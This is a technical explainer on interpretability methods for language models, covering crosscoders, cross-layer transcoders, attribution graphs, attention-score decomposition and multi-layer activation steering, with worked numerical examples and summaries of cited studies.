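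Suppose a feature's direction rotates by 90 degrees between two layers, and a token has h(1) = (4, 0) and h(2) = (0, 6). One latent with activation 2 and decoder vectors (2, 0) and (0, 3) reconstructs both layers exactly. Its penalty is 2 × (2 + 3) × λ = 10λ. Two separate SAEs with decoder vectors of length one would need activations of 4 and 6, so their total penalty is also 10λ. Merging the two latents therefore uses one fewer dictionary entry but doesn't lower the penalty, so a crosscoder's loss is comparable with the summed loss of separate SAEs.

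Lindsey and colleagues also considered joining a latent's decoder vectors into one long vector and using its length in the penalty. In the example this length is √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6, which lowers the penalty to 7.2. This version reconstructs the whole model more efficiently for a given number of active latents, but it is worse at revealing which layers a feature belongs to. Adding a decoder vector of length 0.1 at a third layer would raise the sum of lengths by 0.1 but the combined length by only about 0.001, so a penalty on the combined length does little to remove such small vectors during training.

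### Acausal and causal forms

Crosscoders differ in which layers a latent may use. In the versions that Lindsey and colleagues describe, the main options are these:

| Form | A latent reads from | It reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | all layers | all layers |
| Weakly causal | one layer | that layer and all later ones |
| Strictly causal | one layer | only outputs that the model computes after that point |

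An acausal latent's activation depends on the top layer, so a researcher who wants to subtract its contribution at layer 5 must run the model to the end to find the activation, then run it again with the edit. The activation may also reflect something the model computed only after layer 5.

Weak causality rules this out. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses weak causality for its crosscoders, which are part of an open collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models. The crosscoders cover four layers of each model, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth.

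Weakly causal latents can also simplify explanations of how a model reaches an output. If a latent reads from layer 1 and helps reconstruct layer 10, a researcher can trace an effect at layer 10 directly to layer 1 instead of through a chain of SAE latents. Lindsey and colleagues warn that this causal account probably differs from what the model does. For example, the layers in between may have rewritten the feature, and the effect of an edit at layer 1 would then depend on how those layers processed it.

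Strictly causal crosscoders include cross-layer transcoders. In the form described here, they can't reproduce an attention layer's output, because that output depends on other tokens' vectors.

### Eighteen layers in one dictionary

Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream at every layer of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. They rescaled the activations so that each layer counted about equally in the loss, and tried a range of dictionary sizes and training lengths.

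With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss than the per-layer SAEs. Many SAE latents at different layers were evidently redundant, so the crosscoder could merge them and use the freed latents for other features.

The merging takes extra training compute, though. A crosscoder latent has an encoder and a decoder vector at all 18 layers, so training it takes as much compute as training 18 SAE latents. The compute used to train a crosscoder with 100,000 latents could instead train 18 SAEs with 100,000 latents each, or 1.8 million latents in total. At large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice the compute to match the SAEs' loss.

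When Lindsey and colleagues counted the active latents needed to describe all the layers together, the crosscoder needed far fewer than the SAEs. A feature that persists through the whole model adds 18 active latents to the SAEs' count but only one to the crosscoder's. This count is more relevant to a researcher who wants a short list of things to edit.

Neither of two designs meant to reduce compute offered a clearly better tradeoff between compute and loss. Restricting each latent to a window of neighbouring layers produced a loss between those of the SAEs and the full crosscoder. The loss fell fairly steadily as the window widened, so no window size stood out. A weakly causal crosscoder needed three to four times as many latents as the acausal one for the same performance, but slightly less compute. The weakly causal crosscoder was still slightly less compute-efficient than separate SAEs,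 although Lindsey and colleagues expect that faster code for sparse decoders could reverse this.

McDougall and colleagues reduced the compute needed to train a crosscoder by initialising it with latents from SAEs they had already trained. They went through the layers from the bottom up, copying latents into the crosscoder. Each time they chose one, they excluded the most similar latents in later layers to avoid duplicates. After training, the decoder vectors were still fairly close to their starting values. They take this as a sign that single-layer latents are already good approximations of what a crosscoder needs. It could also mean that training tends to stay near its starting point, which a comparison with a randomly initialised crosscoder could test.

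### Where latents peak and how their directions change

The length of a latent's decoder vector at a layer, its decoder norm, indicates how much the latent contributes to the reconstruction there. In a random sample of 50 latents from the 18-layer crosscoder, most had norms that peaked at one layer and declined on both sides. The decline was sometimes sudden but often gradual, and many latents had substantial norms at most or all layers.

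Lindsey and colleagues caution that a gradual rise in decoder norm may reflect amplification instead of cross-layer superposition. The gradual fall in later layers is also ambiguous, because residual-stream vectors usually grow with depth and the crosscoder was trained on rescaled activations. If the vectors doubled in length while a feature's contribution stayed the same, the feature's decoder norm would halve even though no layer had removed any of the feature.

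The penalty can also distort the norms. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to compare languages and historical periods, notes that a penalty of this kind can shrink a latent's decoder vectors unevenly, so that a shared feature looks specific to one condition. It addresses this by checking whether the latent's direction also explains activations in the conditions where it seemed to be absent. Researchers could run the same check on layers before concluding that a feature has disappeared.

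Most decoder directions were much more stable from layer to layer than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even between layers where the latent's norm remained high. The pattern varied a lot:

- Some latents kept a fairly stable direction wherever they had an appreciable norm.
- Others rotated over about the same number of layers as it took their norm to fade.
- A few persisted through the whole model while their direction changed rapidly.

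Copying along the residual stream would leave a feature's direction unchanged, so something must be rewriting these features. Lindsey and colleagues found a likely cause in the MLP. In their dictionary for an MLP's input and output, the two directions of a shared latent were only weakly correlated on average. The MLP seems to move many features to a new direction without otherwise transforming them.

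How much drift one finds depends on what counts as the same feature. In the single SAE that Lawson and colleagues trained on all layers, a feature whose direction rotates between layers counts as several features. A crosscoder instead counts a feature as the same if it is active on the same tokens. This allows for drift, but a change of content can also look like drift. For example, a latent that is active on the names of capital cities might have a decoder vector that represents "place name" in an early layer and the associated country in a later one. The direction would change because the vector represents a different property of the same tokens.

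If the latent represents the same concept at every layer, a researcher can edit each layer with that layer's own decoder vector instead of reusing a direction from another layer.

### Writing to many layers but reading from few

Decoder norms describe only what a latent writes. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) examined how many layers a latent's activation depends on and concluded that standard crosscoders largely fail to learn cross-layer features.

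They compared two measures. Norm coherence uses the decoder norms N(l) of one latent:

norm coherence = sum of N(l) over all layers / largest N(l)

It is 1 if the latent writes to a single layer and L if it writes equally to all L layers. Functional coherence has the same form but replaces N(l) with a sensitivity S(l). To find S(l), one sets layer l's vector to zero in the crosscoder's input, records the change in the latent's activation as a share of its original value, and averages the size of that change over many tokens:

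functional coherence = sum of S(l) over all layers / largest S(l)

The latent from the two-layer example shows how the measures can differ. Its activation must be 2 when h(1) = (4, 0) and h(2) = (0, 6). Version A of its encoder uses (1/4, 0) at layer 1 and (0, 1/6) at layer 2, so each layer contributes 1. Version B uses (1/2, 0) at layer 1 and (0, 0) at layer 2, so layer 1 contributes the full 2.

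| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation with both layers | 2 | 2 |
| Activation with layer 1 set to zero | 1 | 0 |
| Activation with layer 2 set to zero | 1 | 2 |
| Norm coherence | (2 + 3) / 3 = 1.67 | (2 + 3) / 3 = 1.67 |
| Functional coherence | (0.5 + 0.5) / 0.5 = 2 | (1 + 0) / 1 = 1 |

Both versions reconstruct the token perfectly and incur the same penalty, so the loss gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

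Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on eight consecutive middle layers of each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. In the standard crosscoder for Pythia-410M, the latents wrote almost evenly to all eight layers (average norm coherence was above 7 out of 8) but took most of their information from one or two (average functional coherence was about 2).

These norms are flatter than those in the 18-layer experiment. Using eight neighbouring layers probably contributes, since features have fewer layers in which to appear and fade. The training method also differs. Demou and colleagues limited the number of active latents (64 per token on average) instead of penalising decoder length, so their loss did not directly push unneeded decoder vectors to become shorter.

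A feature can be spread across several layers even if its latent has low functional coherence. If four layers each write a quarter of a feature, a latent could read only the vector after the fourth, which contains all of it. Every latent in the weakly causal design has a functional coherence of 1, because it has only one layer to read from. Reading from several layers can still help, for example by averaging out interference that differs between them. Functional coherence measures whether a latent reads from several layers, not where the model computed the feature.

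Demou and colleagues report that functional coherence is related to meaning. In one of their improved crosscoders for Gemma 2 2B, the latents with the highest functional coherence responded to groups such as verbs of advocacy (7.1) and US states and cities (6.9). Those with the lowest, at 1.0, responded to digits, closing brackets or fragments of words. Norm coherence hardly distinguished the two groups, at 6.7 for the states and cities and 5.8 for the digits. These examples come from the two extremes, so they don't show how strong the relationship is across the dictionary.

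### Shared factors and masked layers

Demou and colleagues trace the problem to two properties of the standard design. The weights at each layer are independent, so nothing encourages a latent to represent the same thing at every layer. The loss also doesn't penalise a latent for relying on one layer.

To link the weights, they built them from shared factors. In the simpler of their two versions, the encoder weight for coordinate j, latent i and layer l is

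E(j, i, l) = sum over r of W(j, r) × U(i, r) × V(l, r)

Each r pairs a direction in activation space (W) with a pattern over the layers (V), and U gives the amount of that pair in each latent. All latents share the same patterns, so updating one pattern changes many latents at several layers together. The decoder has its own factors. The main results use a more flexible factorization in which a layer pattern can act differently on different latents. Both versions had about as many weights as the standard crosscoder.

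They also hid layers at random during training to discourage reliance on one layer. For each token, every layer's input had a 5% chance of being set to zero, and the crosscoder still had to reconstruct all eight original vectors. About a third of tokens had at least one layer missing. A latent that reads from several layers can still respond when one of them is hidden, unlike a latent that reads only from the hidden layer.

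Together, the two changes roughly doubled functional coherence, to about 4 in Pythia-410M, but neither raised it alone. Demou and colleagues suggest that masking pushes latents to use more layers, but that they can spread to new layers only if the weights are linked.

They then tested how well single latents detect known categories, using six tasks such as identifying a news topic or the sentiment of a product review. For each task they picked the one latent that best separated the classes and measured its F1 score, which combines how many of its detections are right with how many cases it finds. The averages, out of 100, were:

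| Model | Single-layer SAE | Standard crosscoder | Shared factors | Shared factors and masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

On the three larger models, the standard crosscoder had a much lower F1 than the SAE, but adding shared factors raised it above the SAE's. Adding masking as well lowered F1 by 5 to 9 points on each model. The best detectors therefore came from the version without masking, whose functional coherence was still about 2, so the gain in F1 can't be due to reading from more layers. In further tests on Pythia-410M, raising the masking rate to 10% increased functional coherence to about 4 but lowered F1 by up to 14 points.

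Shared factors also improved reconstruction, cutting the mean squared error by about 30–50% compared with the standard crosscoder. Masking reduced it little further. On Gemma 2 2B, however, the error with both changes (2.07) was still higher than the SAE's (1.58). This comparison puts any crosscoder at a disadvantage, because its 64 active latents have to describe eight layers, while an SAE with the same settings can use all of its active latents for one.

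To test meaning more broadly, Demou and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the tokens that most strongly activated each latent shared a concept or only a surface pattern. With both changes, the number of latents that clearly represented a concept rose from 160 to 2,045 in GPT-2 small, from 128 to 1,324 in Pythia-410M, from 399 to 1,195 in Pythia-1.4B and from 405 to 3,319 in Gemma 2 2B. Surface latents still outnumbered concept latents by nearly three to one or more in every model except Gemma. Demou and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's reliability is uncertain. They also compared the standard crosscoder only with the version that had both changes, so we can't tell from the counts how much masking contributed.

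The results come from one training run per model and version, and the eight layers leave out the beginning and end of each network. The main experiments test only how well latents reconstruct activations and detect concepts. As with probes, accurate detection doesn't guarantee that steering with a latent will work.

### Editing through crosscoder latents

Several studies steer models with crosscoder latents, but often the crosscoder learns a shared dictionary for two models instead of several layers, which helps to find what further training has changed. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) steered with latents from a crosscoder that paired a reasoning model with its base model, both at layer 15. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026), steering one latent found in only one of two paired models was enough to get the largest effect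 on tool use. These results support using crosscoder latents to steer behaviour, but they don't test whether a latent that spans layers works better than one that doesn't.

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) come closer to such a test in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*. They trained seven existing kinds of dictionary and a new one on eight models, the largest being Gemma 2 2B. For each dictionary, they averaged the latents' activations over positive sentences and over negative sentences, then added a multiple of the difference to the latents at every layer while the model generated text. They did the same with correct and incorrect answers to make the model more truthful.

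Kaneko and colleagues adjusted each method's steering strength until all the methods changed the model's next-token probabilities by the same average amount, so that no method would look better just because it made larger edits. They also compared each steered model with an unsteered one that had the same dictionary's reconstructions inserted, so that reconstruction errors wouldn't be counted as effects of steering.

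In a separate test, they inserted a dictionary at one layer at a time and ablated its strongest latents, between one and eight of them. The results for Gemma 2 2B were:

| Dictionary | Shift in sentiment | Gain in truthfulness | Change in output after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAE | 0.161 | 0.331 | 0.100 |
| Crosscoder | 0.185 | 0.455 | 0.186 |
| End-to-end SAE | 0.193 | 0.471 | 0.205 |
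| Sparse-to-sparse | 0.213 | 0.550 | 0.251 |

The crosscoder steered better than the plain SAE for both properties in all eight models, and ablating its strongest latents changed the output about twice as much. But the end-to-end SAE did better still on Gemma and in most of the other comparisons. Like the plain SAE, it has a separate dictionary at each layer, but it is trained to preserve the model's output as well as its activations. So latents can steer better without spanning several layers, and spanning layers may matter less than training the latents on what affects the output.

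The sparse-to-sparse method trains the latents at each layer to predict those at the next. It steered best in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and property, which suggests that links between layers can help if training targets them directly. But a dictionary that simply forced all layers to share one encoder did worse than separate SAEs in the ablation test on every model.

Every method in the steering test edited all the layers, so the test compares ways of choosing directions. It does not show whether a crosscoder edit at many layers beats a good SAE edit at one. Testing that would require giving both edits the same total strength and having a rule for adding a latent's decoder vectors at successive layers without counting the same contribution twice.

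Latents may also not act independently. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) trained an acausal crosscoder on 17 points in a small story-writing model, before and after its attention and MLP parts. It then measured how well the model performed when the crosscoder's reconstruction replaced the original activations. On a scale from 0 (all latents removed at that layer) to 1 (the original model), the reconstruction scored above 0.9 in the first layer but only 0.13 in the last. Replacing late activations with a reconstruction would therefore seriously damage the model's performance even if no concept were edited. Adding or subtracting one decoder vector avoids most of this damage because it leaves the rest of the activation in place.

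The paper also tested keeping only the strongest latent at each MLP neuron, chosen separately for each neuron and token. In the middle layer, this preserved 10% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered. Most neurons evidently respond to several latents together, so the effect of editing one latent can depend on which others are active. Training the crosscoder to reduce these interactions raised the figure to 63%. Such a crosscoder might make the effects of an edit easier to predict, though the paper did not test steering.

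### One token at a time

All these crosscoders combine a token's vectors from many layers, but not the vectors of different tokens. If a story's sentiment is stored at three commas, the same latent may be active at each comma, but no latent represents the three together. In the story about Carla's cup, a crosscoder would encode the pointer at the final token and the matching address at "coffee" separately, and neither encoding would include the attention that links them.

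*Crosscoding Through Time* uses temporal crosscoders, which learn features across token positions instead of layers. One test concerned backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and returns to an earlier point. The temporal crosscoders detected backtracking at a 40% higher rate than ordinary SAEs, but their advantage in inducing it was only 15%. They performed best on two of four real-world tasks, more than any other method, so reading across positions seems to help with some behaviours and not others.

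## Cross-layer transcoders, and methods that account for attention and sequence

A crosscoder trained on the residual stream shows what a model represents at each layer, but not which computation produced it. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs. Researchers can then replace the MLPs with the CLT's latents, trace how one latent leads to another, and edit the steps in between.

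### From MLP inputs to MLP outputs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each latent i belongs to one layer l. Its encoder vector e(i) reads x(l), the residual stream as it enters that layer's MLP:

z(i) = JumpReLU(e(i)·x(l))

JumpReLU keeps a number that is above a learned threshold and sets any other to zero. The latent has a separate decoder vector d(i, m) for every layer m from l upwards. The predicted MLP output at layer m adds up what all the latents at that layer and below write to it:

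ŷ(m) = sum of z(i) × d(i, m) over all latents i in layers 1 to m

Training minimises

sum over m of ‖y(m) − ŷ(m)‖² + λ × sum over i of tanh(c × ‖d(i)‖ × z(i))

Here y(m) is the real MLP output, λ and c are constants, and d(i) is all the latent's decoder vectors joined into one vector. Since tanh levels off at 1, the penalty for strong latents is close to a count of how many are active.

The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million latents, about 235 of them active on each token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents, 88 of them active on each token, and a reconstruction error of 11.5%. When this second CLT replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts, which were chosen to exclude easy predictions.

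Errors of this size grow from layer to layer. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the missing part of each MLP output back as a constant. They also hold the attention patterns and the rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The corrected version matches the model's output exactly on that prompt, but it may still respond differently to an edit.

### The attribution graph

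With those quantities fixed, the only nonlinear step left is each latent's threshold. Ameisen and colleagues can then draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active latents at particular tokens, along with the prompt's token embeddings, the reconstruction errors and the candidate next tokens. A latent that is active on two tokens gives two nodes. The edge from latent s to latent t is

edge = z(s) × w(s, t)

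where w(s, t) adds up all the routes by which the decoder vectors of s reach the encoder of t, along the residual stream or through attention heads. The incoming edges of t add up to its activation before the threshold.

Suppose latent s reads at layer 2 with activation 3 and writes in direction (1, 0) at layer 2 and (1, 1) at layer 3. Latent t reads the same token at layer 4 with encoder (0.5, 1), and no attention head carries anything between them. The layer 2 output contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and the layer 3 output contributes 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, so the edge from s to t is 6. Removing only the layer 2 output of s would leave three quarters of the edge in place.

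### Editing a node over a range of layers

An edit to a CLT latent therefore has to cover several layers. Subtracting the latent's decoder vector at each layer while the model runs can count the same effect twice. Suppose a latent represents 1 unit written at layer 2 and 1 unit written at layer 3, and the model's layer 3 writes its unit only when the unit from layer 2 is present.

| Edit | Written at layer 2 | Written at layer 3 | Total |
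|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Subtract 1 unit at each layer while the model runs | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Subtract 1 unit from each layer's saved output | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ameisen and colleagues use the method in the last row, which they call constrained patching. They take the MLP outputs from an unedited run, change the latent's contribution at every layer in a chosen range, and hold the resulting outputs fixed, so only the layers after the range can respond to the edit.

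Ending the range early misses some of what the latent writes, but ending it late freezes layers that would have reacted to the edit. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Latents for "Analytics" act mostly through other latents in layer 13 and later that promote saying the acronym. If the range includes those layers, the edit can't work through them. Ameisen and colleagues tried different end layers and kept the one with the largest effect, so their results show the most an edit can achieve.

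In one test, Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which it completes with 95. In the graph, one path handles the last digits. Latents for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate latents for that pair of digits, which promote answers ending in 5. A separate path estimates the size of the sum. When they reversed the sign of the latents for "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, as expected from the graph, because the edit left the size path mostly unchanged.

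The new last digit is harder to explain. 9 + 9 would give an 8, but reversing the latents for "ends in 9" produced 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. The graph showed which part of the answer would change but not what it would change to. The test also required reversing the latents, a larger edit than ablating them. Ameisen and colleagues often had to push latents past zero to change an output, and they suspect that their patches capture only part of each mechanism.

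In a broader test on 20 prompts, they ablated every latent in the graph and measured the change in later latents. The rank correlation between the graph's estimates and the measured effects was 0.72. Some of this agreement is expected, because a direct edge is almost certain to hold when attention is frozen. Chains of several edges are a stronger test, and they are less reliable. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change in the model and in its corrected replacement, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The effects diverged further with each additional layer.

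### A two-step computation rewritten as one step

A CLT can also reproduce every MLP output and still misrepresent how the network computes them. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this on a small network whose weights the researchers set by hand. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first MLP computes the two XORs, and the second combines them with AND.

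The CLT matched the outputs of both MLPs on all 16 possible inputs without activating any second-layer latents. Its first-layer latents activated on particular combinations of the four inputs and wrote the final answer directly into the second MLP's output.

The sparsity penalty favours this shortcut. Suppose both XORs are true for an input, and the network writes each of the three results with length 1 in its own direction. A faithful CLT needs two latents for the XORs and one for the AND. Each has ‖d‖ × z = 1, so the total before applying tanh is 3. A single latent that detects this exact input can write all three results with a joined decoder vector of length √(1² + 1² + 1²), or about 1.73. If c is large, the totals after applying tanh are roughly 3 for the faithful CLT and 1 for the shortcut. Adding the decoder lengths layer by layer, as in a crosscoder, would raise the shortcut's total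 from 1.73 to √2 + 1, or about 2.41, still less than 3.

The resulting graph has no edge from the XOR results to the answer, so it gives a wrong prediction about editing them:

| Edit | Answer implied by the graph | Answer the network gives |
|---|---|---|
| None | true | true |
| Remove both XOR results after the first MLP | true | false |
| Remove the shortcut latent's output at both MLPs | false | false |

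In this network, one edit to the residual stream after the first MLP controls the answer, but an experimenter who trusted the graph would overlook that site. The last row shows that constrained patching can miss the graph's mistake. If the patching range includes both MLPs, the patch deletes the answer directly and seems to confirm the graph. Ending the range after the first MLP would expose the error, because the second MLP would then respond to the missing XOR results.

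Even a shortcut that is right on every input can be wrong after an edit, because the edit puts the network into a state that no input produces, such as a and b being different while the XOR result is missing. The shortcut was never trained on such states.

The evidence from language models is less direct, because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2 small, the researchers found that a CLT often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones. Per-layer transcoders, which predict each MLP's output only from that MLP's input, had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT's influence on the predicted token came from its first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, the influence built up evenly with depth.

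They also compared the two methods on the MIT software licence, in which "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" is followed by "sell". The per-layer transcoders had latents for lists of present-tense verbs. Weakening these latents changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. They found no similar latents in the CLT, whose graph made the prediction look like pure memorisation. The effect of weakening the verb latents is good evidence that they matter, but the researchers call the comparison preliminary because the per-layer transcoders could be adding steps that the model doesn't take.

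Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report more mixed results in *Cross-Layer TopK*. They trained a CLT on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B with exactly 360 active latents per token and no fixed number per layer. Most of the middle layers, which were the hardest to reconstruct, received 12 to 14 each, with a peak of 14.4 in layer 16, so the computation had not simply collapsed into the first layers. But layer 3 received 13.8 although it was easy to reconstruct, and the last layer received only 0.9 because earlier latents supplied part of its output. Either shortcuts or features that later layers merely amplify would produce this pattern.

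Ameisen and colleagues had already described a milder case. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents, which the CLT merged into latents at layer 1. Merging them makes the graph easier to read but hides a loop in which latents for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other. But per-layer transcoders aren't clearly safer, because the two methods matched the model's direction of change about equally well when Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of small changes.

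Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, showed that even a transcoder for one layer can learn the wrong mechanism. The layer took the absolute value of each input separately. One data point made up 5% of the training data, and it had 1 in its first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned a latent just for that point. It then needed fewer active latents to represent the point, but the new latent made each of the three outputs depend on all three inputs.

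Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, penalises the transcoder if its outputs respond differently from the layer's to small changes in the input. In the toy problem this removed the memorised latent. It should also work against the XOR shortcut, because the second MLP's output changes with the XOR results and the shortcut latent does not. Olah warns against enforcing a perfect match in real models, because superposition probably adds small responses that a transcoder shouldn't copy.

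### Why a head attended where it did

Attribution graphs take attention patterns as given. If a model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph shows that the name came from the earlier "Sally" token, but not why the model attended to that token. For a multiple-choice question, the graph shows that the letter B came from option B, but not how the model picked that option.

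Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention scores with pairs of features. Before the softmax, the score between a query token q and a key token k is a product of two linear functions, one of each token's vector. If an SAE writes both vectors as sums of latents, multiplying out gives

score(q, k) = sum over i and j of z(i, q) × z(j, k) × d(i)·M d(j) + terms for biases and errors

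where M combines the head's query and key weights. Each term belongs to one latent at the query token and one at the key token, so researchers can list the pairs that contribute most.

In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads responded to latents on "Sally" that represent the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues removed these latents only from the keys that the heads computed, leaving the name itself in place. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for an aunt. They had to edit roughly 3–10% of all heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, editing fewer than half as many heads was enough, which suggests that other heads normally compensate for the edit.

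Several pairs can support the same link. When the aunt was called "Mary Sue", the second "Mary" attended to "Sue" partly because "Sue" followed an earlier "Mary" and partly because both tokens belonged to an aunt's name. Suppose each pair adds 2 to the score and the only competing token has a score of 0. Attention to "Sue" is then 0.98. Removing one pair lowers it only to 0.88, and removing both lowers it to 0.5. Editing one feature could therefore leave the attention almost unchanged even though that feature supplied half the score.

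Editing attention queries can also change a model's answer. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow. Kamath and colleagues found some heads that attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others that do so when they don't. In the queries of these heads only, they added a latent for red and reduced one for yellow. The first group stopped attending to "banana", the second group started, and the answer became "No".

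For these graphs, Kamath and colleagues used a separate SAE at each layer instead of a CLT. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information crossing three layers can pass through any head or none at each layer, which gives 13³ = 2,197 possible routes. Latents at every layer break these routes into single-layer steps. However, one latent's influence on another through an MLP is then no longer linear, so an explanation may hold only for the prompt studied. The method also explains attention scores one pair of tokens at a time, but after the softmax, each token's attention weight also depends on the other tokens' scores.

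*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) instead looks for small subspaces in the queries and keys that carry a feature. It splits each attention score into contributions from these subspaces and measures how much of the score remains unexplained.

### Sparse replacements for attention

The dictionary of attention units that He and colleagues used to study attention superposition, called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), can stand in for an attention layer as a transcoder does for an MLP. The activation of unit h at token t is

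z(h, t) = sum of A(h, t, j) × v(h, j) over all tokens j up to t

where A is the unit's attention weight and v is a single number that it reads from token j. In Pythia-160M, only the 64 strongest units are active at each token, and training minimises the squared error in the layer's output. Because each v is a single number, the terms of the sum show how much every earlier token contributed.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Lorsa found three units that brought information about 36 to the last token of "36+62=". One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Without the last unit, 34 and 35 would also fit, so editing one unit could make the number ambiguous without removing it.

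The units are not fully independent, though, because groups of 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama share query and key weights. Changing these weights would affect a whole group. He and colleagues gave each unit its own value and output weights but could not do the same for queries and keys, because smaller query and key vectors made the reconstruction much worse.

A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes Anthropic's multitoken transcoders, which build each latent's attention pattern from a weighted combination of the model's own heads. Kamath and colleagues also tried these, but reconstruction errors accumulated across layers and came to dominate the graphs. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that combine Lorsa units with MLP transcoders. Each graph also lists the feature pairs behind each unit's attention, so it shows both what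 moved between tokens and why.

### Latents that persist over successive tokens

He and colleagues also found Lorsa units through which all later tokens in a sentence attend to words about one topic, such as the presidency. They suggest that these units keep the topic available while the model generates text. An ordinary SAE treats each token as a separate example, so its loss does not encourage a topic latent to stay active throughout the sentence.

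*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds on the sequential nature of language, in which neighbouring tokens usually share a topic. A simple way to put this into the loss would be to add a penalty on changes between successive tokens:

μ × sum over i and t of (z(i, t) − z(i, t−1))²

Suppose one latent has activations 4, 4, 4, 4 on four tokens and another has 8, 0, 8, 0. Each latent's activations add up to 16, so the usual sparsity penalty is the same for both. The added term is zero for the first latent and 192μ for the second, so it favours latents that stay steadily active across a whole passage.

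Such a penalty would suit sentiment or topic better than information that belongs to a single token, such as the address at "coffee" in the story about Carla's cup. Applying it to only part of the dictionary would leave the other latents free to switch on and off. A smooth latent might also stay active on tokens where the model holds no copy of the concept, and an edit there would disturb the model without removing anything.

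Persistent latents may also detect a concept better than they steer it, as the temporal crosscoders did with backtracking. A latent active on ten tokens may show where a concept is present, but the model may use the concept at only two of them.

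## Steering at several layers at once

Crosscoders and separate difference-in-means vectors can both supply a direction for a concept at every layer of a model. To steer at several layers, an experimenter must also choose how much of each direction to add. Adding the full amount at every layer makes the total intervention much larger than the amount added at any one layer.

### How additions accumulate

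An addition to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. Adding a vector v after each of ten layers therefore leaves about 10v in the stream after the tenth. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* supports this for Llama 3.1 8B. It found that vectors trained at different layers caused average shifts at the final layer that pointed in similar directions, except when the vector was added at the final layer itself. Vectors added at several earlier layers should therefore mostly reinforce one another.

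Unlike repeated addition, which has no natural limit, repeated ablation never takes the component along v past zero. In the ten-unit example, ablating v after each of layers 6 to 15 removes 1 unit each time, because the previous ablation has already removed the rest.

Suppose a concept has direction d(l), of length one, at layer l, and the aim is a total change of a·d(l) after every layer from layer m upwards. At layer m, the experimenter adds a·d(m). At any later layer l, the stream already carries a·d(l−1) from below, so the vector still missing is

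s(l) = a·d(l) − a·d(l−1) = a·(d(l) − d(l−1))

If the direction is the same at every layer, s(l) is zero at every layer after the first, and a single addition at layer m is enough. The example below uses a = 10 and a direction that gradually changes across layers.

| Layer | Direction d(l) | Total after adding 10·d(l) every time | Vector added under the rule | Total under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
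| 9 | (1, 0) | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| 10 | (0.8, 0.6) | (18, 6) | (−2, 6) | (8, 6) |
| 11 | (0.6, 0.8) | (24, 14) | (−2, 2) | (6, 8) |

After layer 11, the repeated full additions have a combined length of 27.8, while the rule keeps the total at 10.

The rule assumes that the model passes each addition on unchanged. But the next layer may strengthen the addition or cancel part of it, as Patrawala and colleagues found. An MLP may also rotate the added feature to its new direction, and the rule would then rotate it a second time. A safer method is to measure the change that has reached layer l and add only the shortfall. Feedback controllers work this way, and *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) applies one to steering updates at each layer in turn.

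### Growing vectors and shifted inputs

Because residual-stream vectors usually grow with depth, some methods make each addition a fixed share α of the current length:

h(l) ← h(l) + α‖h(l)‖ v(l)

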